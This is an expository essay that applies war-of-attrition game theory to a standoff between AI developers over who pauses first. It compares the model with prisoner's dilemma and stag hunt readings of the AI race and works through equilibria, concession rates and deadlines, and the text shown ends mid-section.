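# Which AI developer holds out longer in a standoff over who pauses first

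## The standoff over who pauses first

In a coordinated pause, several developers of artificial intelligence (AI) stop some of their work at about the same time, usually because that work has become dangerous. The heads of leading AI companies have said they would welcome one, but each would rather not be the first to stop. If the delay harms all of them, they are in what game theorists call a war of attrition, in which each side endures the harm of waiting in the hope that the other will give in. Biologists first used the model for conflicts between animals. Economists later applied it to lobbying and to industry shakeouts, as Levin (2004) recounts in *Wars of Attrition*. Surprisingly, in one well-known solution of the model, the side with less to gain from winning holds out longer on average.

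*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) set out an early plan for a pause. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model fails pauses certain research and development. The other developers are told and pause related work. Work resumes only once precautions are in place and it meets set safety thresholds. The plan has four versions. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure encourages it. In a firmer version, developers agree beforehand on the conditions for pausing, and in another a single auditor tests every developer's models. The strictest makes both the tests and the pause a legal duty. Alaga and Schuett thought the idea promising but saw obstacles, above all antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

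The developer with the failed model stops first, and the others stop after they hear of it. Until the others stop, the first developer loses customers, revenue and its technical lead. It gains little safety, because its rivals are still building systems that could go wrong for everyone. A developer that follows loses far less. It keeps whatever lead it gained after its rival stopped, and it knows that its own stop will end the race.

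At Davos in January 2026, two chief executives described being in this position. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that a "slightly slower pace" might be good, so that society could get the transition right, but that it would require coordination. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he preferred Hassabis's forecast of five to ten years to his own of one or two. The moderator remarked that Amodei could just slow down. He replied, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, that adversaries abroad were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was very hard to get "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down". If the United States stopped selling chips to China, he added, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident the two could work that out. In a separate session, somebody asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause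 if every company and country joined. He said "I think so", according to *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, an article in the newsletter Transformer that week.

### Stakes, waiting costs and the break-even wait

Analysing this standoff requires only a little game theory. A payoff is a number for how much a party values an outcome, all things considered. An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each party, such that no party could do better by changing only its own plan. An equilibrium can be bad for everybody, and a game can have several.

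In a standoff, a developer's plan is a date, such as 1 June, on which it will concede if its rival has not already done so. Conceding means pausing first, or accepting the heavier share of a pause's burden, and it ends the standoff. A date that the rival can predict is a poor plan. A rival that expects a concession on 1 June has good reason to hold on until 2 June, so the developer might as well concede today rather than wait months to do so. A mixed strategy avoids this problem by choosing the date at random, with fixed odds. The odds can equally well describe the rival's uncertainty about when the developer's patience will run out, so the developer need not actually randomize.

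Those odds are easiest to state as a concession rate, which is the chance per month that a party concedes, given that it has not yet done so. A survival curve gives the same information as the probability that the party is still holding out after *t* months. If the concession rate is constant at *h*, the survival curve is *S*(*t*) = e^(−*ht*), and the average time to concession is 1/*h*. A developer with a concession rate of 0.1 per month therefore takes ten months on average to concede, and has about a 30% chance of still holding out after a year and about a 9% chance after two years.

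A developer weighs the rival's odds of conceding against two quantities of its own. Its stake, *v*, is how much better off it is if the rival concedes first than if it does so itself. Its waiting cost, *c*, is what it loses each month that nobody concedes, such as the money it spends to keep up and its share of the risk that somebody's model causes a disaster.

Suppose a developer puts its stake at $600 million and its waiting cost at $50 million a month. If it expects the rival to concede after eight months on average, it expects to spend $400 million to win $600 million, which leaves it $200 million better off than conceding now. If it expects the rival to take fifteen months, it would spend $750 million to win $600 million, so it should concede at once. The break-even wait, *v*/*c*, is twelve months here. It is the average time to the rival's concession at which a party is just willing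 to wait.

If the rival's concession rate stays constant, the calculation is the same every month. A developer that has waited half a year has spent $300 million, which it can't recover by conceding or by holding on. It still faces the same prize and the same odds as on the first day.

*The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) gives a standard definition of the game, whose two conditions correspond to these two quantities. The return to conceding falls as time passes (the waiting cost), and at any moment a player does better if the other concedes first (the stake).

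### What a developer wants if its rival stops

People have also compared the AI race to several other games in which rivals will not back down. A good way to tell these games apart is to ask what a developer would want to do if its rival stopped and if its rival carried on.

| Game | If the rival stops | If the rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Carry on | Carry on |
| Chicken | Carry on | Stop |
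| Pre-emption race | Carry on, with less hurry | Move before the rival does |
| Stag hunt | Stop | Carry on |
| War of attrition | Stop too, glad to have gone second | Wait if the rival seems likely to concede soon enough, otherwise stop |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects are interrogated separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both are better off if both keep quiet than if both betray. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, and a hunter who doubts that the other will turn up will settle for a rabbit.

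Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other, is the easiest game to confuse with a war of attrition. In both, each side hopes the other will yield but would rather yield than have neither side do so. But the winner of a game of chicken keeps driving, which for an AI developer means continuing to build, whereas the winner of a pause standoff also pauses, but later and on better terms.

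A pre-emption race reverses the incentives of a war of attrition. Both sides would benefit from more time to prepare, but each fears that the other will move first and take the prize. Two firms hurrying to patent the same invention are in this position. If one dropped out, the other would still file, but it would check the paperwork more carefully first.

### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Of these readings the prisoner's dilemma is probably the most familiar. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that being months behind in AI could mean being behind for good, so that any arms control agreement would be unstable. Another commentator, Hunter Ash, contrasted AI with nuclear weapons. A country can build a bomb and not use it, which is what makes deterrence possible. With a sufficiently powerful AI, building and using are the same act, and a country that has held back has nothing to retaliate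 with. (Both passages appear in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post that goes on to dispute them.)

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, put this reasoning into a small model. Two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can take over most economically or militarily relevant tasks from people. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that skimps on safety. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. At equal pace each has an even chance of coming first, but if only one accelerates, the careful country's chance drops to *x*. If either accelerates, both bear a disaster cost, *d*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

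(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *d*

or in words, if the extra chance of coming first, multiplied by what coming first is worth, exceeds the disaster cost.

If *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, the left side is 16. Suppose the disaster cost is 10. A country whose rival stays careful gets 60 by staying careful too and 66 by accelerating. If the rival accelerates, it gets 34 by staying careful and 50 by accelerating. Each country therefore accelerates whatever the other does, and both get 50 instead of the 60 they would get if both stayed careful. If the disaster cost is 30, accelerating against a careful rival brings only 46, which is less than 60. Each country then wants to do whatever the other does, so the game is a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma.

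The game of chicken hardly arises in this model. If one country rushes, both already bear the harm from a disaster, so a country that slows down alone does not reduce its own harm. Abraham and colleagues mention chicken only under conditions they call unrealistic, such as when reckless development benefits society on balance.

Restraint is possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. In a version of the model with many rounds, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, and both countries earn higher returns in the meantime by developing carefully than by sprinting, then the threat of answering a sprint with a sprint can hold both back, but only if each can see what the other is doing.

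The Davos remarks are weaker evidence for this reading than they look. Transformer called the executives' position a prisoner's dilemma because each would prefer to slow down but none would do so alone. That is equally true of a stag hunt before the players trust each other, and of a war of attrition while both sides are still waiting. In all three games, both sides prefer a joint pause to an endless joint race. To tell the games apart, we would need to know whether a developer would carry on if its rivals had already stopped and it was free to continue. Hassabis's "I think so" comes close to answering this, but he was asked about a pause that everyone joined, not one his company could stay out of.

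### The arguments against it

The critics mostly accept this kind of arithmetic but dispute the numbers. The forum post gives the simplest version. If neither side builds superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, both get 0. A side that builds it alone has probability *q* of failing to keep control. It gains *W* if it keeps control and loses *D* if it does not. Building while the rival has stopped is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is negative when *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). Above that threshold, the game is a stag hunt. If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10%, and Amodei and Elon Musk have publicly given probabilities at least that high.

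The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose the race, because a developer cannot lose if all its rivals have stopped. Aschenbrenner's fear of being left behind is a reason to keep racing against a rival that is still racing, but not against one that has verifiably stopped.

Ash had put the necessary probability of doom "well north of 50%". By this arithmetic, he is right only about people who value victory more than avoiding disaster. Such people may exist: a commenter on the post pointed out that winning could mean shaping the whole future by one's own values or, for an individual, escaping death from old age. For someone who values victory three times as much as avoiding disaster, the threshold is 75%, and if they put the risk lower than that, they still face a prisoner's dilemma.

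Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, had already made a related argument about states, starting from the racers' own premises. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, racing towards it raises the risk of war between great powers, in addition to the risks of losing control of the technology and harming liberal democracy. States that put survival first should therefore prefer mutual restraint, and the obstacle is a lack of trust.

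*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) examines in more detail when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause, and a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. A state prefers to pause if that loss would be bad enough compared with a safe win, and the loss must be worse to justify pausing while the rival races. For two equally capable states, with a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, the paper's formulas imply that the loss must be about 1.6 times the value of a safe win for a state to pause when its rival pauses, and about 8.9 times for it to pause even when its rival races.

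Below 1.6, each state does best by racing whatever its rival does, and the prisoner's dilemma falls in this range. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state wants to match the other, as in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each would pause whatever the other does. More uncertainty about the technology makes pausing easier. Doubling it in the formulas lowers the thresholds to roughly 0.8 and 2.2. Unequal states can also end up in what Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, where the leader pauses for fear of a catastrophe and the laggard takes the chance to overtake.

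They also argue, citing expert statements, opinion polls and government summits since 2023, that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They may well be right, but we can't tell from polls and summit declarations which side of 1.6 a particular government is on, let alone a particular company. The model also has only two players, and its creators expect that more players would leave less room for a pause. RAND has since published similar work. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and loss of control, to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

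### From stopping together to stopping second

A stag hunt becomes a standoff when one developer has to stop first and whoever does is worse off than the one who stops second. If both could stop at the same instant, each sure of the other, neither would have a reason to wait. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes firms in this position. When the risk of disaster is high relative to the profit from further development, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops, and neither wants to be first.

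The war of attrition therefore applies only if a developer whose rival has stopped would prefer to stop as well. If it would rather keep building alone, its rival's concession does not produce a pause, and the prisoner's dilemma is the better description. Which model fits can differ from one pair of rivals to the next. Amodei expected to reach an understanding with Hassabis but doubted that anyone could enforce one with China. His doubt was about enforcement, so it leaves open what China would want to do if American developers stopped.

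There must also be something to gain from going second, because otherwise both developers might as well stop today. And every month of delay must hurt, which is the easiest condition to overlook. A company whose sales grow each month may find, or simply believe, that the extra income outweighs its share of the added risk. It then loses nothing by waiting, or even gains, so it has no reason to concede however long its rival holds out.

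## Why the party with less at stake waits longer when stakes are known

Suppose going second is worth 5 to lab A and 10 to lab B, in units of, say, $100 million, and each lab loses 1 for every month that nobody concedes. A's break-even wait is then five months and B's is ten. In the known-stakes game, both labs know all four numbers, and each knows that the other knows them.

In the exponential equilibrium, A wins two times in three. Most people would expect B to hold out longer, because it loses the same amount each month as A and its prize is twice as large. Levin, who uses the same numbers in his Stanford lecture notes, calls the result strange and wonders whether A would more realistically give up at once. The algebra is short and fairly easy to check, but it is harder to explain why either lab would behave as it requires.

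### Deriving the concession rates

Count a lab's payoff from conceding on the first day as zero. If lab *i* plans to concede after *t*ᵢ months and its rival *j* after *t*ⱼ months, lab *i* gets

*v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ*t*ⱼ if the rival concedes first

−*c*ᵢ*t*ᵢ if lab *i* concedes first

Both labs endure the standoff for the same number of months, because it ends as soon as one concedes. The game therefore works like an auction in which the higher bidder gets the prize and both bidders pay the lower bid.

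As one step in deriving the equilibrium, *Nonlinear War of Attrition with Complete Information* (Thomas, 2021) shows that a lab can't have a positive probability of conceding at any single moment after the start. Suppose A had a 20% chance of conceding exactly at the end of June. B would then never concede in late June, because waiting a few more days would give it a 20% chance of winning and lose it almost nothing. But then A would gain nothing by waiting through late June, and would do better to concede in the middle of the month.

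Similar reasoning rules out gaps in the dates on which a lab might concede. Suppose A might concede in early September but certainly would not in July or August. B would not concede in those months either, since it could save money by conceding at the start of July. A would then be paying for two months with no chance of winning, so it too would do better to concede at the start of July. A lab also cannot have a last possible date, because its rival would always hold on through the final days before it. Each lab's possible dates therefore continue without a gap or an end. The first day is the one exception, since one lab, but not both, may have a positive chance of conceding at the very start, though neither does in the exponential equilibrium.

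A lab with many possible dates must regard them all as equally good, or it would drop the worse ones. So consider a lab that is deciding whether to concede now or to hold on for a short time d*t*. Holding on costs it *c*ᵢd*t*. In that time its rival, whose concession rate is *h*ⱼ, concedes with probability *h*ⱼd*t*, and the lab wins *v*ᵢ. If the rival does not concede, the lab faces the same choice again. Conceding and holding on are equally good only if

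*h*ⱼ*v*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ, or *h*ⱼ = *c*ᵢ/*v*ᵢ

This equation expresses the break-even wait as a rate. It explains the surprising result because it ties the rival's concession rate to the lab's own stake and waiting cost.

A constant concession rate gives an exponential survival curve, so

*S*ⱼ(*t*) = e^(−*c*ᵢ*t*/*v*ᵢ)

and the rival holds out for *v*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ months on average. In other words, each lab's average hold-out equals its rival's break-even wait. (Anyone who looks this up in Levin's notes should know that his Proposition 1 leaves the *t* out of the last exponent, which is a misprint.)

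A's break-even wait is five months, so B concedes at a rate of 0.2 per month and holds out for five months on average. B's break-even wait is ten months, so A concedes at a rate of 0.1 per month and holds out for ten months on average.

| Time since the start | Chance that A is still willing to wait | Chance that B is still willing to wait | Chance that the standoff is still going |
|---|---|---|---|
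| 1 month | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 3 months | 74% | 55% | 41% |
| 6 months | 55% | 30% | 17% |
| 12 months | 30% | 9% | 3% |

A would last ten months on average if B never gave in. The actual standoff is much shorter because it ends when either lab concedes. Their concession rates add up to 0.3 per month, so it lasts 3.3 months on average. B accounts for two-thirds of the combined rate, so A wins two times in three.

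Both labs expect a net gain of zero, even though A wins more often. A has a two-thirds chance of winning 5 and B has a one-third chance of winning 10, so each wins 3.3 on average. Each also loses 3.3 on average by waiting.

Neither lab can do better by changing its plan. If A plans to give up after three months, it has a 45% chance of winning. That chance is worth 2.26, and A expects to wait 2.26 months, so its expected net gain is zero. If A plans to hold out for a year, the value of its chance and its expected wait both rise to 4.55, so the net is again zero. Every other plan also gives A zero, as it must for A to regard all its dates as equally good.

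The pattern most people expect, in which A concedes at a rate of 0.2 per month and B at 0.1, is not an equilibrium because neither lab would keep to its rate. A would face an average wait of ten months for a prize worth only five months of waiting, so it would concede at once. B would face an average wait of five months for a prize worth ten, so it would never concede. B, the stronger lab, can still be the one expected to hold out longer in other equilibria, but only if A is certain to concede at the very start or has a substantial chance of doing so.

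### Where the model came from

The exponential equilibrium predates its application to unequal rivals. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) tried to explain how animals settle disputes without injuring each other. He separated tournaments, such as two deer locking antlers, from displays, in which the animals don't touch and the one that keeps going longer wins. The larger and stronger animal wins a tournament, but nothing so obvious determines the winner of a display.

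Maynard Smith looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, a behavior that rare mutants cannot displace once the whole population has adopted it. Displaying for a fixed time isn't stable, because a mutant that lasts slightly longer than the others wins every contest. If displaying for that time harms an animal by more than half of what the prize is worth, a mutant that retreats at once also does better. The stable strategy is to vary the time at random, with the exponential odds derived above.

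Maynard Smith gave both animals the same stake, so they gave up at the same rate and each won half the time. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) point out that he also assumed the gains were public knowledge, which is why the animals have to randomize. Levin and *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* allow the two sides to have different stakes, and the side with less to gain then wins more often.

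Maynard Smith noticed that an expected gain of zero looks absurd. If two animals fight over food and on average spend as much energy as the food contains, both should starve. He answered that the stake is the winner's advantage over the loser, not the whole value of the food. Here, that advantage is the energy the loser must spend to find a similar meal elsewhere.

The same answer applies to a pause. A lab that concedes first still gets the benefits of the pause, such as a lower risk of disaster, so those benefits are not part of its stake. An expected gain of zero means each lab does no better on average than if it had paused first on day one, though the pause may still be worth a great deal to both.

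The standoff is still wasteful, because the two labs together expect to lose 6.7 by waiting, exactly the average value of the winner's prize. Maynard Smith remarked that rational beings in this position would agree to toss a coin, with the loser retreating at once. A fair coin would give A an expected 2.5 and B an expected 5, with no losses from waiting.

He also argued that an animal gains nothing by letting its opponent see how long it will last. Contests should therefore vary widely in length, and the eventual loser should display as hard as the eventual winner. He knew of one relevant set of observations, on Siamese fighting fish, and it fit both predictions fairly well. Winners and losers behaved alike until close to the end. This is at least some evidence that animals hide how long they intend to continue, but the observations don't cover contests in which one side openly has more to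 gain.

### What happens when one lab's numbers change

A's concession rate depends only on B's stake and waiting cost. Changing A's own stake or waiting cost, with B's fixed, changes only how fast B concedes, so having less at stake does not itself make A hold out longer.

| Change to lab A | A's concession rate | B's concession rate | A's chance of winning | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
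| None (stake 5, waiting cost 1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 67% | 3.3 months |
| Stake rises to 8 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 56% | 4.4 months |
| Waiting cost rises to 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 80% | 2 months |
| Stake and waiting cost both double | 0.1 | 0.2 | 67% | 3.3 months |
| Waiting cost falls to 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 33% | 6.7 months |

When A's stake rises to 8, A will wait longer for B. B must then concede more slowly to keep A from waiting forever, so A wins less often. Making waiting more painful for A has the same effect as lowering A's stake, and if waiting becomes twice as painful, A wins four times in five. Doubling both A's stake and the pain of waiting changes nothing, because only their ratio matters.

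The last row shows why company size alone doesn't determine which developer holds out longer. A still has half as much at stake as B, but it loses so little each month that its break-even wait is twenty months, twice as long as B's, so B now holds out longer. With half of B's stake, A is more likely to win only if it loses more than half as much each month as B does. A small developer might have less at stake than a large one but also spend far less each month on keeping up.

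Economists and political scientists have found this pattern in other games. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) argues that in equilibrium a heavier fine for speeding reduces how often the police patrol and leaves the amount of speeding unchanged. If drivers sped less, the police would have less reason to patrol, and with fewer patrols drivers would have more reason to speed again. Tsebelis thinks people miss this because they treat a reasoning opponent as if it were the weather. According to Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, that broader criticism held up through a great deal of commentary.

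Governments might make the same mistake with a pause if they expect a lab to give in sooner once it has less at stake. Suppose a government publicly promised A a payment of 2 for pausing first, which would cut A's stake from 5 to 3. In the exponential equilibrium, A's rate of pausing would stay at 0.1 and B's would rise from 0.2 to 0.33. The payment would shorten the standoff, but mostly by getting B to pause.

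Tsebelis's argument is on firmer ground in his own example than it is here. He considers games that have no equilibrium in which each side's choice is predictable, so the players have to settle into some mixture. In a war of attrition, one lab can simply concede on the first day while the other stands firm. After a change in the stakes, the labs might move to that outcome instead of adjusting their rates. (In laboratory versions of other games, people's own payoffs do tend to affect their own choices.)

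These effects also depend on B knowing about the change. Suppose A's stake rises to 8 overnight and B doesn't find out. B still concedes at a rate of 0.2 per month, so A still expects to wait five months, but it would now be willing to wait eight. A's best plan is therefore to hold out for as long as it takes. As common sense would suggest, a higher stake makes a lab more stubborn when its rival doesn't know about it. The higher stake makes the lab more likely to concede first only when the rival knows and each lab has adjusted its expectations of the other.

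A lab would not benefit from shrinking its own stake to win more often. If A's stake fell to 2, B would concede at a rate of 0.5 and A would win five times in six, but the prize would be worth so little to A that its expected net gain would still be zero.

### The premises of the argument

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Going second is worth a fixed amount to each lab, and each month of waiting costs it a fixed amount.
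2. Both labs know both stakes and both waiting costs.
3. Each lab does whatever gives it the highest expected payoff.
4. Neither lab can predict when the other will concede, and neither has a positive chance of conceding at the very start.
5. So each lab must be indifferent between waiting and conceding, for as long as the standoff lasts.
6. A lab that is indifferent concedes at exactly the rate that keeps its rival indifferent.
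7. So the lab with the shorter break-even wait concedes more slowly, and is more likely to win.

The first premise is easy to relax. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson's general version of the game lets stakes and waiting costs change over time, and the rival's concession rate changes with them. If A's stake grew by 1 every month, for example, B's rate after *t* months would be 1/(5 + *t*) instead of a steady 0.2. The chance that B was still holding out after a year would be 29%, compared with 9% in the basic example. This may describe AI developers better if the advantage of going second grows as their systems become more capable.

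The third premise assumes that the players are risk-neutral, meaning that they care about average gains and losses and not about how widely those might vary. Levin notes that only the ratio of stake to waiting cost matters under this assumption. A lab that might run out of cash in a long standoff would probably care about the variation too.

Premise 4 assumes that neither lab gives in immediately, but several economists think an immediate concession is more plausible. *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (Myatt, 2005) calls the exponential equilibrium "quirky" because the stronger player gives up faster. *Reputation and Patience in the “War of Attrition”* (Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson) offers a way of choosing between equilibria, under which the weaker player can end up conceding immediately.

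Premise 6 is doubtful even if the labs are in the exponential equilibrium. If B concedes at a rate of 0.2, A's expected payoff is zero whatever it does. A could concede at a rate of 0.1, as the equilibrium requires, or at 0.05, or on a fixed date, or never. The 0.1 depends only on B's payoffs, because it is the rate that makes B indifferent between conceding and waiting. A has no reason to want B to be indifferent and would much rather B gave up. Morris (2008), in *Purification*, a dictionary entry on mixed strategies, raises the same puzzle about games in general: why would players who are indifferent between their options choose the exact odds that make their opponents indifferent too?

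The equilibrium also does not recover from a small disturbance. Suppose B comes to believe that A's monthly rate of conceding is 0.09. B now expects to wait eleven months, which is longer than its break-even wait, so it concedes at once and A gets its prize without waiting. If B instead comes to believe that the rate is 0.11, it expects to wait only nine months and stops conceding. Both A and B therefore have good reason to seem slightly more stubborn than the equilibrium allows.

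Among animals, natural selection can maintain the right odds without any individual needing a reason to choose them. Maynard Smith considered a population in which most animals' display times are exponentially distributed. He showed that a mutant with a fixed display time does exactly as well against a member of this majority as the members do against each other. Against another mutant, it does worse than a member of the majority would, so selection works against it.

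This defence works only if the animals cannot tell their positions apart. Maynard Smith then considered contests in which both animals can see which of them arrived first. Suppose some animals adopt the rule that the first to arrive stands firm and the other retreats. Against an exponential player, rule-followers and exponential players both have an expected payoff of zero. But when two rule-followers meet, each gets half the prize on average without waiting, whereas an exponential player who meets a rule-follower gets less than 37% of it. The rule therefore spreads, even though arriving first doesn't help an animal in a long contest. Baboons seem to follow a rule like this. In an experiment Maynard Smith describes, a male that had watched another male bond with a female left the pair alone. When the experimenter reversed the two males' roles with a different female, the other male held back.

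Lab A and lab B can easily tell their positions apart because both know that one has a stake of 5 and the other a stake of 10. The biological defence of the exponential equilibrium is therefore weakest in the case where the side with less at stake is supposed to win. There is also no large population of labs going through thousands of standoffs, in which selection could eliminate bad odds.

### The odds as beliefs

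A better defence is to give up the idea that either lab randomizes. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in their lecture notes *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, discuss several interpretations of a mixed strategy and find fault with most of them. People who act at random on purpose, such as poker players who bluff and tax authorities who choose whom to audit, usually do it to influence somebody else, so they care what the odds are. A tax authority wants taxpayers to know that it audits people, and it prefers some audit rates to others. In the equilibrium, however, each player is supposed to be indifferent among all the odds it could choose.

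Perhaps instead each lab's date depends on something its rival can't see, so a deliberate choice looks random to the rival. Osborne and Rubinstein object that if the hidden factor has nothing to do with the payoffs, it is a strange basis for a serious decision. They imagine a manager whose choices depend on what he had for breakfast, so that a change in the price of eggs could upset the equilibrium. *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs* (Harsanyi, 1973) avoids this objection by letting the hidden factor affect the payoffs slightly. Each lab might have a small, private reason to prefer one date to another, such as a cash forecast that only its board has seen. The lab then has a definite best choice, but its rival can still only assign probabilities to that choice. However, the labs no longer know each other's payoffs exactly, so they are playing a slightly different game.

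*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) keeps the payoffs known and has each player make a definite choice. A player's mixed strategy describes what the other player thinks that choice might be. For example, Lab A might have decided to concede on 14 March. Lab B doesn't know the date and thinks A has about a 10% chance of conceding in any given month, so A's concession rate of 0.1 describes B's belief.

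This removes the need for premise 6, because A no longer has to aim at any particular rate. Aumann and Brandenburger's result instead requires each lab to know the payoffs, know that the other is rational, and know what the other expects of it.

Suppose B thinks that A might concede on any of a great many dates. B knows that A is rational, so B must think that every one of those dates would be a best choice for A, given what A expects of B. They can all be best choices only if A expects B to concede at a rate of 0.2. If A expected a higher rate, it would never concede, and if it expected a lower one, it would concede immediately. The same argument with the labs exchanged shows that B must expect A to concede at 0.1. (Aumann and Brandenburger prove their theorem for games with a finite number of possible actions. A lab can concede at any moment, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but the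 reasoning for two players is the same.)

This reading also makes the effect of changing A's stake easier to understand. If A has more to gain and both sides know it, A will be willing to wait for a more stubborn rival. For A to remain indifferent about when to pause, it must therefore believe that B is more stubborn than before. B's stake has not changed, so B must believe the same thing about A as before.

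*Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* combines this approach with an older idea, that players mix to hide their intentions. Each player privately estimates how likely its opponent is to find out its mixed strategy. In almost every case, the player then has a strictly best choice, and the overall behaviour is close to the original equilibrium. Secrecy matters in a pause standoff because planning to pause on a predictable date is a poor strategy.

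Treating the odds as beliefs makes the result easier to accept, but also weaker. Osborne and Rubinstein complain that this reading predicts only that each player will choose a best response to its beliefs. In the exponential equilibrium, every date is a best response, so A could give up tomorrow and B could hold out for two years without contradicting the theory. The two-in-three chance of A winning is what an observer who shares both labs' beliefs would expect. It need not match how often the lab with less at stake would win in a long series of real standoffs.

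That may not trouble a theorist who never meant to predict behaviour. In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, Rubinstein (1991) takes the view that game theory studies the concepts people use when they reason about conflict. On this view, the derivation shows which expectations two labs could hold about each other without contradiction, but that isn't enough to tell which lab will pause first.

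The labs would also need to know a lot about each other's expectations. Aumann and Brandenburger admit that knowing what somebody else thinks is a strong requirement, and they give an example of how it might happen. A woman buying a car knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and knows what they are, so she knows what he expects of her. AI developers have no comparable record of earlier pause standoffs. Without one, it is hard to see how B would come to expect A to concede at a rate of 0.1, or how A would know that it did. B might just as easily expect A, with half as much to gain, to give in on the first day. If A knew that B expected this and would therefore never concede, A's best choice would be to give in on the first day.

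## Other equilibria and the party that might never concede

In the known-stakes game, if lab A plans to concede on the first day, lab B loses nothing by planning never to concede. Given B's plan, A does best to concede at once. These two plans therefore form an equilibrium, in which B wins without waiting. It is also an equilibrium for A to plan never to concede and for B to give in at once, even though B has twice as much to gain. Levin calls such outcomes efficient because the standoff ends before either lab loses anything by waiting.

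When B is the winner, its plan to keep waiting is credible. Even if A were still holding out on the second day, B would go on waiting as long as it still expected A to concede at any moment, because it would lose very little by waiting one more day. In *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson apply a test called subgame perfection, which requires each player's plan to be a best response from every point in the game, including points the players never expect to reach. Without a deadline, the outcome in which A concedes and the one in which B concedes both pass this test.

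### Between the two extremes

There is also a continuum of equilibria between these two. In each, either A or B concedes at the very start with some probability. If it doesn't, both labs then concede at the rates of the exponential equilibrium, 0.1 per month for A and 0.2 for B. Those rates can't change, but the probability at the start can take any value, because that lab gets zero whether or not it concedes then. Only one lab can have a positive probability of conceding at the start. If both did, each would rather wait a moment to see whether the other had conceded.

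| Who may concede at the very start | A's chance of winning | Average length | A's expected net gain | B's expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, for certain | 0% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A, with probability 0.9 | 7% | 0.3 months | 0 | 9 |
| A, with probability 0.25 | 50% | 2.5 months | 0 | 2.5 |
| Neither (exponential equilibrium) | 67% | 3.3 months | 0 | 0 |
| B, with probability 0.5 | 83% | 1.7 months | 2.5 | 0 |
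| B, for certain | 100% | 0 | 5 | 0 |

A is no longer the lab more likely to hold out longer once its probability of conceding immediately exceeds 25%. So the claim that the lab with less at stake holds out longer is true in only some of the equilibria. The exponential equilibrium is also the worst for the two labs together, since in every other equilibrium one lab does better and the other does no worse. The labs would disagree about which of those other equilibria to choose.

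Gieczewski (2023), in *Evolving Wars of Attrition*, notes that several papers, including Maynard Smith's, avoid choosing among equilibria by considering only the exponential one. He thinks this is sensible when the two sides are equal. When they are unequal, the weaker side is more likely to win in that equilibrium, which he calls "an implausible prediction".

### Deadlines

A deadline can remove the exponential equilibrium. Suppose that after twelve months a government will impose a pause and toss a coin to decide which lab bears the heavier burden. The toss is worth half of each lab's stake, which is 5 to B and 2.5 to A. From month 7 onwards, B would rather wait for the toss than concede, even if it knew that A would wait too. A reaches that point only at month 9.5. So if the standoff is still going in month 8, A concedes, because B is certain to hold on and the toss is still too far away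 for A to wait for it.

B can work this out on the first day. At worst it must wait seven months for a prize worth ten months of waiting, so it never concedes. A then has nothing to wait for and concedes at once. A later deadline gives the same result, though the reasoning takes more steps to get back to the first day.

Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson show that when a deadline eventually makes waiting for the end worthwhile, a mixed equilibrium usually exists only if both players reach that point at exactly the same time. Unequal players would do so only by coincidence. But if both labs had a stake of 10, they could concede at constant rates until month 7 and then both wait for the coin toss.

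What happens at the deadline also matters. In one of their examples, an oil firm loses its lease if it has not drilled by a certain date. A pause standoff would be similar if a government threatened both labs with a penalty worse than conceding. Either lab might then concede immediately, but a mixed equilibrium would exist only if the labs could act at fixed times, such as once a day, rather than at any moment. That equilibrium would correspond to the exponential one. It is a little worrying that its existence depends on such a detail.

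A deadline can also affect only one lab. Levin argues that a player whose money will run out on a known date does better to quit at the beginning than to fight on until then. If both labs know that B's cash will last only a year, A will certainly hold on for the last five months. B would therefore concede before those months begin, and the same reasoning, repeated for earlier dates, leads B to concede on the first day, although it has more at stake.

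### A 1% chance of never conceding

Most standoffs have no fixed end, so something else has to narrow down the equilibria. Kornhauser and colleagues did this by adding a specific "irrational" strategy for each player. The simplest such strategy is never to concede, which Levin's notes analyze.

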